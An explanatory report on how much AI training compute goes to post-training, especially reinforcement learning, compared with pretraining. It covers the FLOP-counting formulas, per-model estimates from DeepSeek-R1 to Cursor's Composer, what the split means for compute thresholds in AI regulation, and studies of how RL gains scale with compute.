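# The share of AI compute spent after pretraining, and what it means for regulation by compute threshold

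## What is counted as compute, and how it divides between training stages

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers use it to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements for models above 10²⁶. When officials chose these thresholds, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a growing share of compute for later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, and still more to run the finished model for users. Estimates of the later stages' share depend heavily on which operations are counted and which total they are divided by.

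### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The text is divided into tokens, fragments roughly the length of a short word. Pretraining starts with random weights and trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions or follow instructions.

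All training after pretraining counts as post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same procedure as pretraining to a far smaller collection of good answers, often with the reasoning written out. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own training material. It makes several attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A scorer grades each one, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a set of tests for code. Where no such check exists, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to grade the attempts.

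Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this pipeline around chess, which makes the stages easy to tell apart. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, so that the models learned which moves people tend to play. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning traces, in which several possible continuations come before the final choice. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

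Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the developer deploys the model. Running it is called inference. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering can use many times more compute per question than one that answers immediately, without any change to its training.

The boundaries between stages can be unclear. Many developers insert a "midtraining" phase of selected data between pretraining and RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares this staged approach with a unified one, which mixes the midtraining data into both pretraining and RL. The unified runs have no separate midtraining stage, so anyone who wants a compute figure for each stage has to decide where to count the operations spent on that data.

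### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count is the total number of operations performed, rather than the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate.

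Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a fair estimate, because the count follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual approximations go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and a technical report on a code-generation model, *CWM* (2025), derives them plainly. When a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the token, the software must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. That backward pass costs about twice as much, because it involves two sets of calculations, one for the weights and one for the inputs. Learning from a token therefore costs 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter, and generating one costs only the first 2:

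- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters used per token, called active parameters. A model with 10¹² parameters in total, of which 5 × 10¹⁰ are active, takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary "dense" model with 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters.

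Both formulas leave out the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on those before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a dense model of around 10¹¹ parameters with standard attention, including it adds roughly a tenth to the total when the text is 12,000 tokens long and doubles the total at 120,000 tokens. The omission hardly matters for pretraining on short documents, but it makes the formulas underestimate the compute used for RL on long tasks.

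In RL, the model generates each rollout, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then trains on it, which takes 6, for a total of 8. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this count to a model of about 7 billion parameters. The RL stage ran for 50 steps, each with 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, at an average of 4,200 tokens per rollout. This comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fine-tuning before it made three passes over 46,000 examples and used twice as much compute.

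The figure of 8 holds only if the developer trains exactly once on everything the model generates. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a more general rule: 2 × parameters × tokens generated, plus 6 × parameters × tokens trained on. The two token counts can differ widely. If all the attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, a method that learns by comparing them learns nothing from that problem, and developers often discard such rollouts. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of predicting whether an AI agent will succeed from the steps it takes, used a similar filter. It had a model try 400 tool-use tasks ten times each and kept only the 200 on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Some training recipes also run a frozen copy of the starting model over every rollout, to keep the new weights from drifting too far, which raises the total to about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

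### A worked example

Pretraining a dense model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) on 10¹³ tokens (10 trillion) uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If RL then generates 10¹² tokens and trains on all of them, it uses 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Excluding fine-tuning, which is small here, the post-training share is 0.8 / 6.8, or about 12%.

The share of compute spent after pretraining depends a lot on how much generated text the developer filters out. If the developer generates 10¹³ tokens and trains on only a tenth of them, RL takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for generation and 6 × 10²³ FLOP for training. The share rises to 30%, although the model is trained on no more text than before.

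Measuring compute in chip time gives yet another split. A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. Utilisation is low during generation because the model produces text one token at a time, and the chip spends much of each step waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. At the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.125, each RL operation takes twice as long as a pretraining operation, and RL's share of chip time is about 21%. On the Nvidia H800 chips in their calculation, pretraining would take about 6.7 million chip-hours and RL about 1.8 million. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $13.5 million and $3.6 million.

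These utilisation figures are uncertain. The appendix to the same article gives a range of 0.01 to 0.10 for RL, well below the range in its main text. At an RL utilisation of 0.05, the RL run in the example would take 40% of the chip time but still account for 12% of the FLOP. So even if a developer says what fraction of its cluster RL takes up, calculating RL's share of FLOP also requires the utilisation of each stage.

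The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate training compute in either of two ways. The first multiplies the model's parameter count by the number of training tokens and by 6. The second multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. The hardware estimate is therefore only as accurate as the utilisation figure. Precision complicates it too, because chips perform more operations per second on lower-precision numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally.

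### Three things to divide by

The shares given so far are fractions of the compute used in one model's final training, meaning the pretraining and post-training that produced the released weights. In a joint 2025 article, policy writers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI list work that adding up these two stages leaves out, such as training reward models, using large "teacher" models to train smaller ones, and generating synthetic text for pretraining. For phi-4, a Microsoft model unusually dependent on synthetic text, they estimate that generating the text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining.

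A second denominator is all of a developer's R&D compute, which also covers trial runs, failed ideas and models that are never released. The third adds inference for users. OpenAI's 2024 spending shows how much the three differ. Epoch AI puts it at about $5 billion for R&D compute and $1.8 billion for inference, based on press reports of documents the company had shown investors. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of the R&D figure. The last column below applies the 21% from the worked example as an illustration, not an estimate for OpenAI.

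| Denominator | OpenAI's spending, 2024 | Final training runs as a share | Post-training in those runs, if 21% of their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 100% | 21% |
| All R&D compute | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| All compute, including inference for users | about $6.8 billion | 7.1% | 1.5% |

The 2% covers only the post-training of released models, and trial runs of RL are counted elsewhere in the R&D budget. The share of R&D that goes to all post-training work could be several times larger, but OpenAI's published totals do not list it separately. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

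Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that Denain and Wu also examined. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if a family of video models is excluded. The three companies in the study are a small sample, but they differ widely in size and business, and final runs made up less than a quarter of R&D spending at each.

The split between R&D and inference is less stable. R&D made up nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its share at roughly half in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up about 60%. Z.ai, which had few paying users in the first half of that year, spent about 95% on R&D. As a company gains customers, post-training will therefore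 shrink as a share of its total compute, even if its training doesn't change.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Of these quantities, lawmakers chose training compute, largely for practical reasons. A developer fixes the size of the model and the amount of data before an expensive run begins, so it can estimate the total in advance, and duties such as securing the weights can apply during training. An outsider can check the figure afterwards. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, which left small firms and universities well below the threshold.

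Regulators can use compute as a rough indicator of a model's capabilities. Experiments have shown that a model's prediction error falls predictably as pretraining compute increases, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

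They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that the known regularities linked performance to pretraining compute, and that developers fine-tune the same base model so many times that measuring every version would be a heavy burden. Fine-tuning also used little compute then, usually about 1% as much as pretraining. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers likewise put pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when officials were drafting the EU's act. If post-training added only 1%, leaving it out could change a model's legal status only if its pretraining compute was just below the threshold.

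## Disclosures and reconstructed estimates of the post-training share

Pretraining took an estimated 90–99% of training compute when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, which left 1–10% for everything after it. That estimate describes models from before late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which popularised the term "reasoning model" for a system that has learned through RL to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers have since put far more compute into RL, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how a model's training compute divides between stages. The available figures come mostly from smaller companies, several of which publish their models' weights, and from outsiders who reconstruct the split from technical reports. These figures put the post-training share anywhere from under 0.01% to 85%, partly because training differs between models and partly because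 the sources count different things.

### Reconstructing RL compute from outside

An outsider can start from the number of tokens or from the number of chips. The token method needs the settings of the RL run:

1. Multiply the number of training steps by the problems per step and the attempts per problem. This gives the number of rollouts.
2. Multiply by the average length of a rollout to get the tokens generated.
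3. Multiply by the model's active parameters and by the operations per parameter per token, usually about 8.
4. Compare the result with pretraining compute, which follows from the same parameter count and the size of the pretraining data.

The estimate multiplies together the quantities from the first three steps, so a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the result. Technical reports often give the number of training steps but omit the number of attempts per problem, or show the average length only as a curve on a chart.

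Epoch AI used this method for Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model. Its RL stage had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, or about 46,000 rollouts. Epoch read the average length, 10,000 tokens, from the middle of a chart. With 14 billion parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining. Using 8 FLOP instead of 6 would raise the total by a third, which would still be less than 0.01%.

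The chip method estimates compute by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100 hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 30%, and got 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the Llama model that Nvidia started from. But 30% is a typical figure for pretraining. With the 5–20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the same chip-hours give 2.5 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. The peak speed is also uncertain, because Nvidia generated the rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit.

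Before RL, both models had already learned from reasoning written by stronger models. Phi-4-reasoning learned from o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron learned from DeepSeek-R1. That may be why they needed so little RL. Epoch AI cautions that neither model is a good guide to systems such as o1, which had no stronger reasoning model to learn from.

### DeepSeek-R1, estimated and then disclosed

Both methods apply to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 builds on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It first applied RL directly to this model to make R1-Zero. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero output, and ran RL again to produce R1.

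Soon after the release, Ege Erdil estimated R1-Zero's training compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Charts in DeepSeek's paper suggested about 8,000 steps and an average of about 4,000 tokens per rollout. The paper did not give the number of problems per step or attempts per problem, so Erdil assumed 1,024 problems and 64 attempts, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. That makes 524 million rollouts and 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, RL would have taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% as much as pretraining, for a post-training share of about 17%. Erdil called these two assumptions the biggest source of uncertainty.

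DeepSeek later published the missing settings in an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts, compared with the 65,536 Erdil had assumed. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. With Erdil's average rollout length and compute per token, the RL stage took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Those two inputs may be low. Rollouts had grown to around 8,000 tokens by the end of training, and Erdil's 8 FLOP leaves out both the second forward pass that training requires and the pass through a frozen reference copy of the model. Allowing for these raises the total to about 2 × 10²² FLOP. R1-Zero's RL therefore used between 0.2% and 0.6% as much compute as pretraining.

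The chip-hours support the lower figure. DeepSeek ran 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. At full theoretical speed, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5.5 × 10²³ in 8-bit, so Erdil's 6 × 10²³ is too high. The corrected count implies a utilisation of roughly 2–5%. Erdil had considered about 5% and judged it unrealistically low.

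Erdil's early estimate put the cost of R1-Zero's RL at about $1 million, roughly five times DeepSeek's figure of $202,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour. The FLOP estimate was 30 to 100 times too high because Erdil assumed too many rollouts. The dollar estimate was much closer because Erdil also assumed too high a utilisation, which reduced the estimated chip-hours and offset much of the excess from the rollouts.

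DeepSeek reports spending 147,000 chip-hours on R1: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million, so post-training accounts for 5% of the combined chip time. Excluding R1-Zero as a separate model lowers the share to less than 2%. The total leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

The correction also makes fine-tuning a larger share of post-training compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, in two or three passes, which takes 2–3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is negligible next to Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL stage, but it may be nearly half of what the RL stage actually used.

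Other estimates rest on the early figure that R1-Zero's RL took one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI suggested this figure as a possible baseline for o1, and its joint article with Google DeepMind writers repeats it.

### Why the share differs in FLOP and in dollars

R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining but at most 0.6% as many operations. When both stages run on the same chips in the same number format, the two ratios are related as follows:

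RL cost ÷ pretraining cost = (RL FLOP ÷ pretraining FLOP) × (pretraining utilisation ÷ RL utilisation)

Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges put the last factor between 0.75 (0.15 ÷ 0.20) and 7 (0.35 ÷ 0.05), with a value of 2 at the midpoints. If RL performs 10% as many operations as pretraining, a share of 9%, it could account for between 7% and 41% of the spending on the two stages. R1-Zero is at or beyond the upper extreme, even though the extremes assume an unlikely-sounding combination of the best case for one stage and the worst case for the other. R1-Zero's high figure is partly due to DeepSeek pretraining V3 in fast 8-bit arithmetic.

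RL on long software tasks adds costs that FLOP counts don't include. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, trains its Composer models on coding problems, each in its own virtual machine. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines on ordinary processors. Cursor pays for the machines, but the usual FLOP formulas don't count the operations they perform.

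The same report shows how estimates based on chip-hours can be too low. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated Composer 2's rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, so the hours on Cursor's own training chips cover only part of the RL run. Cursor also used 4-bit arithmetic for the forward pass and 8-bit for the backward pass, so converting its chip-hours at the 16-bit peak speed would undercount the operations.

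### Partial disclosures: o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2

When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of training compute against scores on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. On the chart, the final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI takes it to be RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis measured total training compute, a model with so little would probably have failed nearly every problem.

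The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 gives o3's post-training share only if o1's RL compute is known. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind guess that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though they are not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If o1's RL took 10% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would make o3's RL as large as its pretraining, and the share would be 50%. If o1's RL took 1%, o3's share would be 9%. If o1 resembled R1-Zero, whose corrected figure is 0.2–0.6%, o3's share would be only about 2–6%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. That supports the lower figures, at least for o1, although Amodei could only guess at other companies'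 spending.

In July 2025, xAI made a similar statement about Grok 4, saying it had spent ten times as much compute on RL as for Grok 3, as Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. xAI also described the RL run as "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. If "pretraining scale" means as many operations as pretraining, the post-training share is 50%. If it means as much chip time, the share is 33% of FLOP at Denain and Wu's midpoint utilisations, and between 12% and 57% across their full ranges.

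In the announcement, xAI also attributed a sixfold gain in compute efficiency to better infrastructure and algorithms. If the tenfold increase is in operations and the sixfold gain is in operations per chip-hour, Grok 4's RL took only about 1.7 times as many chip-hours as Grok 3's.

DeepSeek came closest to publishing a post-training share. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". If cost means FLOP, post-training made up at least 9% of the two combined. If it means dollars, a budget of exactly 10% could correspond to between 1.4% and 13% as many operations as pretraining.

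The wording also leaves unclear which pretraining compute the 10% is measured against. DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing to pretrain an existing model on about 946 billion tokens, about 6% as much text as it used for V3. The 10% presumably refers to the whole of pretraining, since a tenth of that extra stage would be a small budget to advertise. DeepSeek also doesn't specify whether the budget includes the compute for separate specialist models, which it trained with large-scale RL in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used to write training data for the final model. If it doesn't, adding that compute could raise the figure considerably.

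DeepSeek clearly considered 10% a lot. It says open models do poorly on hard tasks partly because they get too little compute in post-training, which suggests that most of them were below 10% at the end of 2025.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor reported a much higher share in February 2026. It scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, adds that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model, which puts the post-training share above 50%. If the 20-fold increase took RL just past pretraining, Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

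In May 2026, Cursor followed with Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model with 32 billion active parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. On its product page, *Composer*, Cursor puts its own additional training and RL at 85% of the model's compute. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports the rest of Cursor's chart as 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes both, and the company does not separate the two. For Composer 2, Cursor did the continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, using the same method as ordinary pretraining. Counting that stage as pretraining would lower the post-training share by an unknown amount. The compute attributed to Moonshot may also include some post-training, which would raise the share.

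Cursor has not published the total in FLOP either. In the post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, a commentator named elie compared Composer 2.5's budget to pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that budget includes the Kimi stages, Kimi K2's 7.5% share would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model with 32 billion active parameters on 26 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is possible but may be high.

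Cursor's shares are high partly because it started from base models that took little compute to pretrain. The company thinks Composer 2 is probably smaller than competing closed models of similar ability. The same amount of RL compute would be a smaller share of the total if the pretraining run were much larger. Cursor is now training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and its RL compute will then be measured against its own pretraining.

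### Hours by stage in a 2026 report

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, an October 2026 technical report on a model for Indian languages, lists chip-hours for every stage its developers ran: about 35,000 H200 hours for continued pretraining, 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for RL. Fine-tuning and RL together make up 34% of the recorded hours, but RL alone accounts for 1.4%, so a high post-training share need not mean a large RL run.

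The list starts with continued pretraining, so it leaves out the compute that first produced the base model, which would lower the 34% if included. The list also excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and the compute used for translating text. The listed hours are not quite comparable, because those for the long-context stage include start-up and recovery time.

The table brings the estimates together. Shares are post-training divided by pretraining plus post-training, in FLOP unless the table names another unit.

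| Model and date | Numerator | Denominator | Share | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical models when the EU drafted its AI Act | All post-training | All training | 1–10% | Epoch AI with Google DeepMind writers | General estimate, not tied to named models |
| o1, 2024 | Reasoning training | GPT-4o pretraining plus reasoning training | Under 9% | Epoch AI with Google DeepMind writers | Both the base model and the RL compute are guesses |
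| R1-Zero, January 2025, early estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL | V3 pretraining plus RL | 17% | Epoch AI | Assumed 128 times too many rollouts per step |
| R1-Zero, corrected | 0.6–2 × 10²² FLOP of RL | V3 pretraining plus RL | 0.2–0.6% | Calculated from *DeepSeek-R1* | Average rollout length |
| R1, January 2025 | 147,000 chip-hours, including R1-Zero | V3 pretraining plus these hours | 5% of chip time | *DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI | Under 2% without R1-Zero |
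| o3, 2025 | Ten times o1's RL | Unknown | About 2–50% | Calculated from Epoch AI | No absolute figure for o1 or o3 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 140,000 chip-hours of RL | Original Llama pretraining plus RL | 0.4% | Epoch AI | Utilisation; omits fine-tuning |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL | Phi-4 pretraining plus RL | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI | Average length; omits fine-tuning |
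| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL "at pretraining scale" | Pretraining plus RL | 50%, or 12–57% if equal in chip time | Calculated from Quantum Zeitgeist | Unit of comparison |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Post-training budget | Pretraining plus post-training | At least 9% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | FLOP or dollars; specialist models |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training | Base pretraining plus post-training | Over 50% | Digital Applied | Secondary source; no absolute figures |
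| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Cursor's additional training and RL | All training, including Moonshot's | 85% | Cursor | Includes continued pretraining |
| Indian-language model, October 2026 | Fine-tuning and RL | Recorded hours, without original pretraining | 34% of chip time | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | Omits the original base model |

The table includes no 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so outsiders cannot tell whether post-training now takes a tenth of these companies' training compute or most of it. Its models are also a poor sample to generalise from, because Cursor and xAI advertised their large RL runs, and several of the models with tiny RL stages had learned their reasoning from a stronger system.

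Better scores on existing transparency measures would not necessarily reveal the post-training share. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, checks whether they report the compute of the final training run. The indicator requires a single number for all stages, so a developer could satisfy it without breaking the compute down by stage.

### Final training runs within the R&D budget

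Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025.

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the training FLOP of each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database. They divided this by the chips' peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Because companies pay for training months before a release, they compared each year's spending with the cost of the models released in the year starting one quarter later. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the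 base only once. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Each draw used one price and one set of utilisation figures for all models, so an error in these assumptions would shift every model's cost in the same direction.

The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share is 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for its other models, because the denominator still includes R&D spending on video. Z.ai's bill covers only compute from outside suppliers. If the company also did research on its own hardware, its R&D total was higher and the true share may be lower than 12.3%.

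Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their R&D compute to final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not. Both are also much smaller than the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the two combined. OpenAI is the only frontier company in the comparison, and its figure is for 2024, the year it released o1.

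## Scaling experiments with reinforcement learning and inference

A developer deciding how to divide its compute needs to know how much another unit would improve the model at each stage. Researchers have been able to estimate this for pretraining since 2020, because prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. Comparable experiments for RL date mostly from late 2025 and 2026. They all show diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in RL compute adding roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score for a while and then fewer, but how soon the gains level off varies between experiments. Running a finished model for longer also raises its scores, often with less compute than further RL would take, but only on problems it already has some chance of solving.

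### A saturating curve for RL

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of the experiments trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. In the standard setup, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per training step. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from training and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

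They fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after C hours of chip time, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, and B is 2. The model scores 45% at C_mid. Doubling the compute from there adds 9 points, a second doubling adds about 4, and a third adds just over 1.

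To test the curve's predictions, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve. In a second test, on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The longest run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, on newer chips, so the study reaches the scale of a real reasoning model from early 2025. But the extrapolations cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, whereas OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3. A moderate error in the fit is also hardest to see at the end of a saturating curve, where it is flattest.

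The ceiling depended heavily on details of the method. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, far more than the margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. The team combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

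The pretrained model also mattered. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to a particular model, recipe and set of problems, and a developer that reaches it can change any of the three. Khatri and colleagues measured performance on problems from the same collection as the training set. Scores on AIME rose too, but the team did not try to establish how well the gains transfer to other subjects.

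### Rival curves in later studies

Other researchers have fitted a simpler law to RL, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over a short range, this law is hard to distinguish from a saturating curve, because the middle of the curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. The table continues the example above and compares the curve with its tangent at C_mid.

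| Compute relative to C_mid | Saturating curve | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 35% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 54% | 55% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% |
| 8 | 60% | 76% |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) tested both laws on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. The laws were fitted to the first 200 training steps, and training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The mixed run levelled off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. A small change to the training data therefore changed which law predicted better, and the first 200 steps gave no clear sign of this. Both laws predicted mathematics scores more reliably than scores in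 coding and planning.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a third form, a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by a constant fraction. They trained 63 models, based on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and wrote the law as:

log(error) = −k(N) × log(C) + E(N)

The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model of N parameters learns from RL, and E(N) sets its starting level. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With small amounts of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one, because each step on the larger model uses more compute and so fewer steps were possible. Fits to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion model's efficiency well, and an equation of the same form also fitted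 Meta's Llama 3 models.

Tan and colleagues also found that reusing each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm when the total number of training examples stayed fixed, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. RL can therefore grow further on a limited set of good problems than their number suggests. But training on mathematics barely improved coding or science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found gains on some unrelated tests and losses on others. In both studies, a curve for mathematics is a poor measure of a model's general ability.

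Total compute also doesn't fully describe an RL run. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides that compute into generating rollouts, updating the weights and running any model that grades the rollouts. The same budget can go to a larger model with fewer updates or a smaller one with more. For RL outside language modelling, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute, which would let developers use small runs to choose these settings for larger ones.

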